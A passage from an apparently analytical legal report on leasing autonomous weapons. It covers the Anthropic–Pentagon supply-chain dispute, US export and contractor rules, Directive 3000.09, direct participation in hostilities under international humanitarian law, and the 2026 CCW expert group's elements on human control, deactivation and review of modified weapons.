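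Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

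The department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may use it. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also said that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits go well beyond the two restrictions left at the end of the talks, so he may have been describing earlier terms.

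The Anthropic dispute is a limited guide for a foreign client that leases a weapon, because the client in that case was the vendor's home state. It could threaten to commandeer the product, exclude the company from a huge market, and argue its case in its own courts. A small state that leases drones from an American company can do none of those things, and the vendor's government may support the vendor's veto. The Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing a fleet of leased weapons and training crews to use the new ones would probably take far longer.

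### American law on leases and armed drones

American law treats weapons leased by the government differently from weapons leased by a company. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president lease items from the military's own stocks to a friendly state, generally for no more than five years. The president must tell Congress in advance about leases of a year or longer. The president can also end any lease at any time, so a client that signs one accepts a US government veto from the start.

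The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations treat sending a weapon abroad as an export whether or not ownership changes, so a company can't avoid the need for an export licence by leasing instead of selling. For a short lease, the company may be able to use a temporary licence, which covers unclassified equipment that stays in the exporter's ownership and returns to the United States within four years.

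The same rules count repair, maintenance and training for a foreign force as "defense services", which need separate approval. This matters more for a lease than for a sale, because the vendor does more of this work under a lease. The State Department can suspend or revoke these approvals on foreign-policy grounds. The vendor's technicians would then have to stop work even if the company wanted to continue, and within days the lack of support would prevent the client from using the weapon.

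The client must also accept limits on use. American law allows arms transfers for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and the client needs permission to pass the weapon to anyone else. Officials mainly check where exported weapons are and who holds them, through the Golden Sentry programme for government sales and Blue Lantern for commercial ones. Inspectors can find afterwards that missiles are missing from a depot, but they have no part in deciding when the client fires one.

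The United States used to presume that it would refuse to export large drones, which it treated much like long-range missiles under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier states. Successive administrations loosened this policy, and in September 2025 the State Department said that it would review large drones as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft, though it still decides case by case. Since 2015, American policy has also asked recipients to use armed drones in line with international humanitarian law and only where they have a lawful basis for force. A client that broke these promises could lose future supplies, support or spare parts, usually after the strike had taken place.

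### Does the Arms Trade Treaty cover a lease?

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires member states to assess the risk of serious violations before they allow an export of conventional weapons. It covers "transfer", defined as export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. The text mentions neither sales nor leases, which leaves some room for argument, but the better reading is that a lease is covered when the weapon crosses a border into another state's possession. The treaty exempts weapons that a member state moves abroad for its own use while it keeps ownership. This exemption doesn't fit a drone that a company rents to a foreign air force, because the drone is for the air force's use.

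The treaty has little direct effect on the arrangements described so far. The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party, and Israel has signed without ratifying, so the treaty doesn't bind the countries that Foundation's robots and IAI's drones come from. It is also unclear whether the treaty covers a client that licenses only targeting software, because it lists only physical equipment, parts and ammunition.

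Where the treaty does apply, a lease gives the home state more chances to act than a sale does. An exporting state must assess a sale once, before delivery, and is encouraged, but not required, to reassess it if it learns something new. A lease comes up for renewal, and the weapon still belongs to a company under the home state's jurisdiction. If the client bombs a market in the second year, the home state can refuse to authorize a renewal for the third. Whether the home state would share responsibility for the bombing if it allowed the renewal is a separate legal question.

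### For and against a vendor's veto

The strongest argument for a veto is that it may be the last check on a client that misuses the weapon. A government's own rules of engagement won't restrain it if it intends to attack civilians, and its soldiers may be afraid to refuse. The vendor also knows the weapon's weaknesses better than the client. If its engineers learn that the model confuses ambulances with launchers in snow, most people would want them to be able to disable the weapon in snow until they fix the problem.

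The case against letting a vendor stop its client from firing is partly about democracy. Citizens can vote out a government that fights badly, but not a foreign company's board. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, a company may decline the government's business, but an army can't plan around a supplier that accepts the business and keeps a say in how its technology is used. The Starlink case strengthens the objection, because one businessman judged whether an attack on the Russian fleet would escalate the war, and Ukraine could not appeal his decision.

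A vendor's veto can also cause deaths. If the vendor's server fails, or its lawyers suspend the service, while missiles are approaching a city, the interceptors won't launch. An enemy who can't defeat the weapon might bribe, threaten or hack the company that can disable it. A company with a remote shutdown could also use it in an ordinary commercial dispute, such as one over rent.

The case for a vendor's veto is good when it consists of known limits and safety stops for known faults, but poor when the vendor judges each operation. If the lease sets a geofence around a neighbouring country and the client tests it, both sides know the limit, and the client can refuse the lease or buy another weapon for that border. The power to switch off a weapon during a battle is far more dangerous, because the client can't foresee how the vendor will use it, and the vendor will seldom know enough about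 the battle to use it well. A home state's veto over supplies falls somewhere between these. The home state answers to its own voters, not the client's, but its veto usually works slowly, so the client has time to change course or find another supplier.

When a vendor vetoes one target, an autonomous weapon may attack another instead. Suppose the vendor's software bars a drone from attacking anything within a kilometre of a power station. The drone skips a rocket launcher there, keeps searching with its remaining four hours of fuel, and attacks a vehicle elsewhere that matches its target profile. The vendor did not order that attack, and the officer who launched the drone still had release authority for it, but the drone would have hit the launcher if the vendor had not ruled it out.

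## Who may lawfully fire, and can it be the vendor's employee?

Whether a vendor's employee may fire the weapon depends on two bodies of law. National law determines whom a state may put in charge of its weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the consequences for a person who fires one, including whether the enemy may attack that person and whether a court may try them for having fought. IHL does not forbid a civilian to fire, but some national rules do, so an arrangement can comply with IHL and still break national law.

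### American rules on who may fight

American law calls some work "inherently governmental". The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines this as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The category includes acts that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property, and combat plainly belongs in it.

Pentagon Instruction 1100.22 sorts the department's jobs into those for soldiers, civilian officials and contractors. It reserves operating a weapon against an enemy force for the government, and its examples include bomber crews and drone operators. A contractor may not do this work from anywhere, including an office in Nevada. Contractors may still give technical advice on how to operate the weapon, or provide other support that leaves them no discretion, even in direct support of combat. Instruction 3020.41 covers contractors who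 work with American forces abroad. They can maintain equipment and carry supplies, and commanders may let them carry a gun for self-defence, but they may not take over inherently governmental work.

The answer then depends on what counts as discretion. In February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed as many as 23 civilians. Analysts in Florida, at least one of whom worked for a contractor, had been watching the drone video and reporting what they saw to the drone's crew. Formally, the contractor only described images and soldiers decided whether to attack, but a description such as "adult men" or "children" can determine that decision.

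The same difficulty arises with software. An engineer who lowers a confidence threshold appears to provide technical support, but the change can affect more strikes than any single operator's approval. Instruction 1100.22 was written in 2010 with people who fly aircraft and launch missiles in mind. An American commander could comply fully with it and still let a company set the confidence threshold at which a weapon proposes a target.

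### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, regulates the weapon much more closely than the person who fires it. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which fits a company technician as well as a sergeant. The directive is stricter about advisers, since only federal employees and active-duty service members may sit on the working group that helps senior officials review autonomous weapons. A separate department rule, Instruction 1100.22, keeps contractors from launching these weapons.

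CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 reissue that the original policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. The directive has a general rule on human judgement and also requires senior officials to review the riskier systems. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these systems before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve them again before the forces field them.

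The main exemptions from this review are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against attacking objects, such as incoming missiles. A Phantom robot would therefore need no senior review if its operator picked every target, but it would need one if it picked people to shoot by itself, because the exemption for defensive systems applies only when the targets are equipment. Leasing would not exempt the American military from the review, because the department counts a weapon as fielded once it is available for operational use, "regardless of the acquisition approach".

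A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions or target sets take it outside the original approval. Adding a new class of target would probably require one. The update in the constructed example, which made alerts less reliable without adding a class, might not, since somebody would first have to notice how much the weapon's behaviour had changed. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

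The directive requires foreign sales and transfers to go through the existing procedures for protecting American technology. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States would lose exclusive control over the weapons once they left the country. The procedures cover whether a foreign state should have the technology, but not who in that state, or in the vendor's workforce, may launch the weapon.

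### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and it requires a review every year afterwards. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this.

The order leaves the content of the update fairly open. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems deliberately and in ways that respect the chain of command and "operational authorities", and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgement rule, and it does not mention contractors who operate weapons.

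Under that general policy, American agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon carries this out, an American commander will have a say over updates that could change a weapon's targets. The memorandum gives no such right to foreign clients that lease the same product, so they would have to bargain for it.

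The speed of the rewrite worried Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, who wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would change the definitions to treat the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter a good deal for software licences, because the directive would then directly cover the product of a company that supplied only the targeting program. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead.

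The new version of the directive was still pending when Tan wrote on 24 July, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it as due in early September. The order to update the directive did not cancel the 2023 text, which is the latest confirmed version and stays in force until the department replaces it. That deadline has now passed, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a successor. American law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

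Congress may also write part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would bind a future secretary who wanted to rewrite the directive, but the committee's draft has no legal force, and its wording again leaves open who counts as an operator.

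The 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons that pass the review. According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

### Britain and Germany

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. The American directive is about human judgement. In 2022, the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Both policies describe how much a human should do and leave whom that human works for to other rules.

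Britain's practical answer to whether the vendor's employee may fire is to make that employee a military reservist. Under the Reserve Forces Act 1996, a company can agree that some of its employees will join the reserve forces, and the state can then call them up to do their usual job in uniform. These sponsored reserves include some of the crews of the Royal Air Force's Voyager tanker aircraft, which a company called AirTanker owns and supplies under a long contract. When sponsored reserves deploy, a military commander can give them orders and military law applies to them.

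The same arrangement could, in principle, make a vendor's drone pilot a lawful combatant. It works best when the company and the armed forces belong to the same country. An engineer from California is unlikely to enlist in the army of a small state that leases six drones, and may not be eligible.

Article 33(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, assigns the regular exercise of sovereign powers, as a rule, to public servants who owe the state a special duty of service and loyalty. Lawyers argue about how many exceptions "as a rule" allows, but there is a strong case that deciding to kill on the state's behalf falls within the rule's core. The Heron TP contract fits this reading, since Airbus does not list weapons release among its services.

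Ukraine allows companies' own air-defence teams to fire under Air Force command, a practice the Pentagon's instructions rule out. Where national law permits it, the employee's legal position depends on international humanitarian law.

### What a civilian loses by fighting

In a war between states, the people who may fight are combatants, essentially the members of a state's armed forces. The enemy can attack them at almost any time. In return, captured combatants become prisoners of war and have combatant immunity, so the enemy may not prosecute them merely for fighting, though it can still try them for war crimes.

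Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, armed forces include all organised groups and units under a command that answers to the state for its subordinates' conduct, provided they have an internal disciplinary system. A company team that takes its orders from an air force and falls under military discipline might therefore belong to the armed forces, regardless of how its contract describes it. A technician who reports to a manager in another country almost certainly does not. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though they accept many of its rules as custom.

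Everyone who isn't a combatant is generally a civilian, and the enemy may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Lawyers call this direct participation. A vendor's employee who participates directly loses protection from attack while doing so, and the enemy need not count that person as a civilian when it weighs the expected civilian harm of a strike against the military advantage.

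The risk of prosecution lasts longer than the loss of protection from attack. A vendor's employee has no combatant immunity, so an enemy who captures them can try them for murder or property damage, even if the strike hit a lawful target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, direct participation by a civilian is not in itself a war crime, so charges for participation alone would fall under ordinary criminal law.

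Under the Third Geneva Convention, contractors who accompany an army with its authorisation get prisoner-of-war status if captured. Lawyers disagree about whether they keep that status after firing a weapon. Even if they do, it governs their treatment in captivity and does not give them a combatant's immunity from prosecution for fighting.

A vendor's employee could in theory also count as a mercenary, who has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war under the protocol. The definition is narrow, and a person must meet all its conditions. These include being recruited specifically to fight, fighting for private gain with a promise of much more pay than a soldier of similar rank, and not being a national or resident of a party to the conflict. An engineer hired to fix drones would usually not meet the first condition, but a foreign pilot hired to attack targets might meet them all.

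In a civil war, no one has combatant immunity. The client state's own law determines whether its contractors may shoot at rebels, though they still lose their protection from attack if they participate directly in hostilities.

### The Red Cross committee's three tests

The treaties don't define direct participation. In 2009 the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, after several years of meetings with military and academic lawyers. The guidance proposed that an act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests.

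The first is the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects from direct attack. The harm need not occur.

The second is direct causation. The act must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does. Building up an army's general ability to fight does not count. Driving ammunition from a factory to a port is therefore indirect, while delivering it to a gun crew that is firing is direct.

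The third requirement is belligerent nexus, meaning a connection to the conflict. The act must be designed to help one side and hurt the other. A thief who steals an army lorry to sell it harms the army, but not to help its enemy.

The committee also counts preparing for a specific attack and travelling to and from it. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular raid qualifies, but moving them between warehouses does not.

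Many lawyers think this is too narrow, and some of the experts at the meetings did not want their names attached to the result. The United States has never accepted the guidance as a whole. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists a range of factors to consider, including how much an act contributes to combat and how close it is to the fighting in time and place. A wider definition lets an army attack more of the enemy's contractors, but it also exposes more of its own to attack.

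### Five jobs for a vendor's employee

When a technician at a depot far from the fighting replaces a drone's worn motor, the repair restores military capacity, so it may pass the first test. It fails the test of direct causation because the technician doesn't know which attack the drone will make, or whether it will make one. The depot may well be a lawful target, but an attacker has to count the technician's death in a strike on it as civilian harm. The same probably applies to an engineer who trains a recognition model months before a war, though some experts in the Red Cross meetings doubted whether it should apply to specialists whose knowledge might decide a war.

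On the committee's reading, whether repairs near the front count as direct participation in hostilities depends on their purpose. A technician in a forward workshop who replaces cameras on whatever drones arrive is doing general maintenance. If soldiers need one drone for a midnight raid and the technician repairs its launcher and fits the warhead, the work has become preparation for a specific attack. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, drew the line somewhat earlier in *Humanitarian Law and Direct Participation in Hostilities by Private Contractors or Civilian Employees* (2005). He accepted that depot maintenance was indirect, but counted fuelling, pre-flight checks and minor local repairs of battle damage as direct participation when they prepare equipment for battle. Under his approach, a vendor's ordinary field engineer might participate directly several times a day.

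Software updates sent during an operation are a harder case, because the lawyers of 2009 had little reason to think about them. Correcting the battery display does not directly affect the enemy. But an engineer who sends a new radar signature to drones already searching for that radar gives them what they need to find it. This resembles passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces, which the committee treats as direct participation. The argument for treating the update the same way is stronger if the drones attack by themselves, because no operator makes a decision between the update and the strike.

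The third test, a connection to the conflict, complicates the answer. If the engineer sends the signature at the client's request to help with this attack, the connection is plain. If the vendor sends the same update to every customer on the first of the month, and one customer happens to be in the middle of an attack, the engineer did not design the act to harm that customer's enemy, though the target could be destroyed in either case. The engineer may not know about the battle, and the committee exempts people who are wholly unaware of their part in the fighting. A vendor could therefore protect its staff by keeping them ignorant of operations, which would make the updates more dangerous for everyone near the drones.

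Steering the machine remotely during an attack is a much clearer case of direct participation. In the committee's example of a drone strike, the person who flies the drone, the one who marks the target with a laser and the one who controls the missile all participate directly, because each is an integral part of the same operation. A company pilot who flies a Heron TP towards a target would therefore be participating directly even if a soldier pressed the button, but one who moves an unarmed aircraft between rear bases would not. A contractor who handles only take-off and landing, as Americans at first did for the French Reapers, falls in between. Launching a drone on an armed mission looks like part of that attack, while recovering one after routine surveillance looks more like support, though lawyers could reasonably disagree about both.

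Firing a weapon passes all three tests. Activating an autonomous weapon is the equivalent of firing it, so a technician who launches a radar-hunting drone for an eight-hour search participates directly in hostilities, even if soldiers chose the area and nobody pulls a trigger afterwards. The delay does not break the causal link, since the committee accepts that a mine or a time bomb causes its harm directly.

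For remotely controlled weapons, the committee limits the loss of protection to the act itself and its immediate preparation, since the person doesn't have to travel. Read literally, this means the technician who launches the drone at six might regain civilian protection a few minutes later, while the drone goes on searching until two in the afternoon. Critics of the guidance have long complained that it lets people alternate between fighting and protection. The complaint is stronger for autonomous weapons, because one brief act can produce hours of fighting.

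| Vendor's task | Likely to harm the enemy? | Direct cause, or integral to an attack? | Done to help one side? | Direct participation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot repair | Possibly, through added capacity | No | Usually | No, by wide agreement |
| Front-line repair | Yes | Only if it prepares a specific attack (ICRC); often (Schmitt) | Yes | Disputed |
| Software update during an operation | Depends on the update | Probably, if it supplies targets for the attack under way | Yes if the client asked for it, doubtful if routine | Unsettled |
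| Remote steering | Yes, on an armed mission | Yes, during an attack | Yes | Yes, with doubts about take-off and landing |
| Pressing fire or activating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An employee who participates from an office in the home state may lose IHL protection from attack for a few minutes, but if that state is not at war, other rules restrict any attack on its territory. One of its residents would also be fighting in a war that the state had not joined.

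American rules and IHL agree at the two ends of the table and differ in the middle. Instruction 1100.22 allows a contractor to give technical support in combat, but under IHL the contractor can still be a lawful target while giving it. An employer who tells staff that their work is "not combat" because the Pentagon allows contractors to do it would be advising them poorly.

### What the Montreux Document asks of states

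The Montreux Document sets out what international law already requires when states deal with private military and security companies in armed conflict, and adds a list of good practices. Switzerland and the ICRC led the drafting, 17 states endorsed it in September 2008, and about 60 now support it. It is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties. Its definition of military services includes maintaining and operating weapons systems, so a vendor that maintains a leased drone used in armed conflict can fall within it, whatever the company calls itself.

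The document's "contracting state" is the client state here. It keeps its own obligations under IHL when it hires a company, and it may not hand over tasks that IHL expressly gives to a state authority, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It must also do what it can to make the company respect IHL, for example through orders, training and penalties. Criminal and civil law determine whether these duties make anyone liable for a bad strike.

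The Montreux Document does not list firing a weapon among the tasks that only a state authority may perform. It recommends that a state deciding what to contract out consider whether a service could draw company staff into direct participation in hostilities. It also recommends checking the company's past conduct, requiring its staff to know international humanitarian law, and monitoring the work. Under the document, the company's home state should consider the same risk of direct participation when it authorises services abroad. A 2013 Swiss law goes further and forbids companies based in Switzerland to take a direct part in hostilities abroad.

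The good practice is easy to follow for pilots and launch crews, because a ministry can tell from the job title that the work involves fighting. It is much harder to follow for software support, because a single contract can cover an update to the battery display in peacetime and a new radar signature during an attack, and the same engineer may send both.

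## What do international human-control proposals require of a leased weapon?

The Montreux Document is about the people companies send to work in a war. For autonomous weapons themselves, the closest thing to international rules is the "elements" for a future agreement that the UN expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. The elements aren't binding, as Panama's delegate pointed out when the chair presented them, according to the UN transcript. But they show how much states can agree on, and earlier drafts contain stricter clauses that may return in later talks. Neither the elements nor the drafts deal with leases separately, so applying their clauses to a lease takes some interpretation.

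### How the experts reached consensus

In 2023 the member states of the CCW told the group of experts to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The experts then met for 30 days over three years, while their chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text. By December 2025 they had provisionally agreed on much of it, but no part would be final until the whole text was.

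The last session opened on 31 August 2026 to negotiate a draft from July. Any state could block consensus, so the chair had to cut anything that a single state refused to accept. By 3 September he had removed a paragraph against making or transferring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. That day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records regrets from the Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile. Norway called what remained a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would find a weaker text hard to accept.

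The text then became weaker. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still commenting on a clause about changes to a weapon's mission parameters, the limits and goals set for its mission. According to that afternoon's United Nations transcript, the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock" so that they could finish late on the official last day. They adopted the report that night. The next week, France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", and Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes.

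| Provision | December 2025 draft | Drafts of June to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control needed for lawful use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability cannot pass to a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes | Yes, until 3 September | No |
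| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without a human | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No | Yes | No |

Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability, but the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS uses none of those words. They returned in 2026 and disappeared again at the end.

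It is less clear whether the clauses on the chain of command, on limits to area and duration, and on deactivation were agreed. No state named them among the losses the following week, but Norway said the report listed only some of the measures for keeping human control. The Red Cross committee said the report mostly recalled general rules instead of giving operational guidance. It is safer to treat the December wording of these three clauses as a detailed proposal than as agreed text. Even the December draft used "should" for most of these measures and "must" or "shall" for only a few duties.

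### Which parts of a leased system count

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", and the chair told delegates that the new words mean the same thing. Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without that data. The old wording excluded the station because the battery did not need it, but parts can "operate together" much more loosely.

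This matters for a lease because some parts may never leave the vendor's premises. Suppose a leased drone sends images to the vendor's server, which classifies the vehicles and returns a list of targets. Under either wording, the server is probably part of the weapon, since the drone can't select a target without it. Under the new wording, a vendor's database that only improves the list might count as well. Sari points out that such components could then fall under a state's duty to review new weapons. A client that examined only the drone would have reviewed only part of the system, and its lawyers would have no right to enter the vendor's building to examine the rest.

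The definition also excludes from autonomy any task that "a human being operating the system" performs, but it doesn't specify who must employ that person. Under paragraph 25, a vendor's pilot who picks each target therefore counts the same as a soldier who does so.

### A responsible chain of command

Under the December draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons operate "under a responsible chain of command and control" and that a human assesses the legal obligations. A lease can easily meet these requirements if the client's own soldiers launch the weapon. A contractor-operated service can meet them only if the vendor's staff take orders from the client's commanders and answer to them for disobedience. Ukraine's company air-defence teams, which work under Air Force command, might qualify, but a launch crew that takes instructions from a manager abroad would not.

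The clause covers only how a weapon is operated. The engineer who retrains the recognition model does not operate the weapon in any ordinary sense, so the client could have a flawless chain of command from the minister to the launch crew that excludes the person with the most influence over the target profile. The requirement for a human to assess legal obligations helps a little, because it applies in particular to the effects of identifying and selecting targets, and an officer can't assess those without knowing what the engineer changed.

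### Effects that the users can anticipate and limit

Under the December draft, states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects of these weapons. The draft includes suggested limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. Those responsible are most naturally the client's commanders, so a vendor's assurance that its own engineers can anticipate the effects would not be enough.

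The four limits depend on the vendor to different degrees. A commander who restricts a drone to a stretch of coast for eight hours can check those limits with a map and a clock. A restriction to "rocket launchers" is less secure, because the vendor's model determines which objects count as rocket launchers. The most dependable limit may be the one on the number of attacks. In the invented example, an update reduced the share of genuine alerts from 77% to 49%. If the weapon attacks on every alert and the officer has allowed two attacks, it will hit an average of one civilian object per mission after the update, compared with about one every two missions before it. The cap doesn't make the weapon more accurate, but it keeps a bad update from causing fifteen wrong attacks.

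The client also needs information to anticipate the weapon's effects, and the final cuts to the text left the client worse off. The July draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes. Explainability was removed first, according to Chile's statement on 3 September, and the other three followed. Traceability would have been the most useful to a client, because it implies records that show why the weapon attacked a particular object, and the client could have cited the requirement when it asked the vendor for logs. The chair said the adopted report does require that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. A client can cite that requirement, though a vendor could argue that a training course and a manual satisfy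 it.

### Changes to the mission

Under the December draft, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning". On a literal reading, that human could be a vendor's technician who widens the search area or lowers the confidence threshold from an office abroad, because the clause restricts changes that the system makes. It would prohibit a drone from lowering the threshold itself through machine learning during a patrol.

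That reading would defeat the purpose of the clause, which appears in a list of ways to secure human judgement over lawful use. The technician has not seen the commander's orders and knows nothing about the village beside the road. "Human intervention" ought to mean a decision by someone the client has put in charge of the mission when the clause is read with the one on the chain of command.

Two delegations used language that fits this narrower reading better. Turkey spoke of mission parameters that a human being had "previously authorized", and Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for "human authorisation" of material changes to mission and target parameters. Authorising is narrower than intervening because only a person with authority can do it. Norway's "target parameters" would also cover a new threshold more clearly than "mission parameters" does. If the clause comes back in the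 next round of talks, a client state should want it to require "authorisation" and to state who may give it.

Turkey's delegate also recorded that the clause did not rule out autonomous functions within authorised limits, such as navigation and self-protection. That seems reasonable for navigation, for example when a drone flies around a storm. Self-protection is more problematic if it includes shooting, because a leased vehicle could then attack a target that no commander chose.

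### Who can switch it off

The December draft also calls for weapons that states can deactivate "in a timely manner", or that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. It doesn't specify who should be able to deactivate them. The client's officer or the vendor could have that control, or a timer could deactivate the weapon automatically.

If only the vendor can shut the weapon down, the lease arguably meets the wording of a deactivation requirement but probably not its purpose. If an officer learns that ambulances with unfamiliar radio equipment have entered the area a leased drone is searching, and has to telephone the vendor and wait for an engineer, the deactivation may come too late. The vendor could also deactivate the weapon when the client does not want it to. A clause meant to strengthen human control would then give the vendor a justification for building the remote veto that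 clients fear.

For a drone without a data link, only the second half of the clause can apply. The vendor's designers would have to build in a timer or a boundary, and the client could test either one before accepting the weapon. A timer suits a lease better than a switch on the vendor's server because it works without the vendor's cooperation when the weapon is used.

### Reviewing a modified weapon

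Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention ownership or purchase. A state that rents a weapon for its forces has adopted it, and has probably acquired it too, so a lease doesn't remove the duty. The vendor's home state may have reviewed the same model, but it will have done so under its own treaty obligations and for its own military operations, so the client still has to reach its own conclusion.

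Article 36 refers to new weapons but does not specify when a modified weapon counts as new. The Red Cross committee's 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. Similarly, under the December draft, states should review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

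The invented update would meet that test because it quadruples the rate of false alerts, but only someone who had measured that rate would know. The draft gave the duty to states and did not ask vendors to tell their clients about a change or to supply the test results that would show whether it was significant. It encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews but allowed for "commercial restrictions on proprietary information", a phrase that protects the vendor and is the only reference to its interests in the December text.

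The experts could not agree to keep the clause. Ireland called its removal a disappointment. The American delegate said that "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" needed more time, and France also wanted further work on it. These statements do not settle whether existing law already requires a second review. The better view is that it does when an update changes what a weapon attacks, because otherwise a state could review a harmless version and then field a different one.

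A duty to review every update would be unworkable for software that changes weekly, and it would discourage clients from accepting updates that fix dangerous faults. A client could instead record, in its first review, the results its lawyers relied on, such as the share of alerts that proved genuine on its own test images. Later updates would need a full review only if their results fell outside those recorded, and a short check otherwise. The contract would need to let the client refuse or delay an update during the review. Few states are known to have standing procedures for weapon reviews, and the small states that lease weapons because they can't build them are among the least likely to have staff who could test a recognition model.

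### Transfer, and persons under a state's jurisdiction

Under the December draft, states would refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that no one could use in compliance with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. This clause would have affected vendors most directly, since it applied to the vendor's home state when the weapon left and to the client when it arrived.

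Even if states restored it, its rule on transfers might not cover a lease. The CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines describes a transfer as involving both physical movement across a border and the transfer of title to the mines and control over them. Under a lease, the vendor keeps the title. Negotiators might copy that definition, since their mandate told them to consider the existing protocols, and a vendor could then argue that it had not transferred anything. That argument looks weak when a foreign army holds and fires the weapon, and a drafter could rule it out by adding one phrase. The word "acquiring" would still cover the client.

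On 3 September, India raised the related risk of diversion, in which weapons end up with people not meant to have them. A lease might reduce that risk, because the vendor expects its property back and has a commercial reason to keep track of it.

Another December clause would require states to "prevent and suppress" violations by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. The home state has jurisdiction over an engineer who works there, and the client has jurisdiction over the territory where its forces launch the weapon, so both states could have duties over the same update. But the clause applies only to violations of law, and sending a poor update is not in itself a violation. The home state would clearly have a duty if its engineer knowingly helped a client attack civilians, but it is doubtful that it would have one if the engineer merely made the alerts less reliable.

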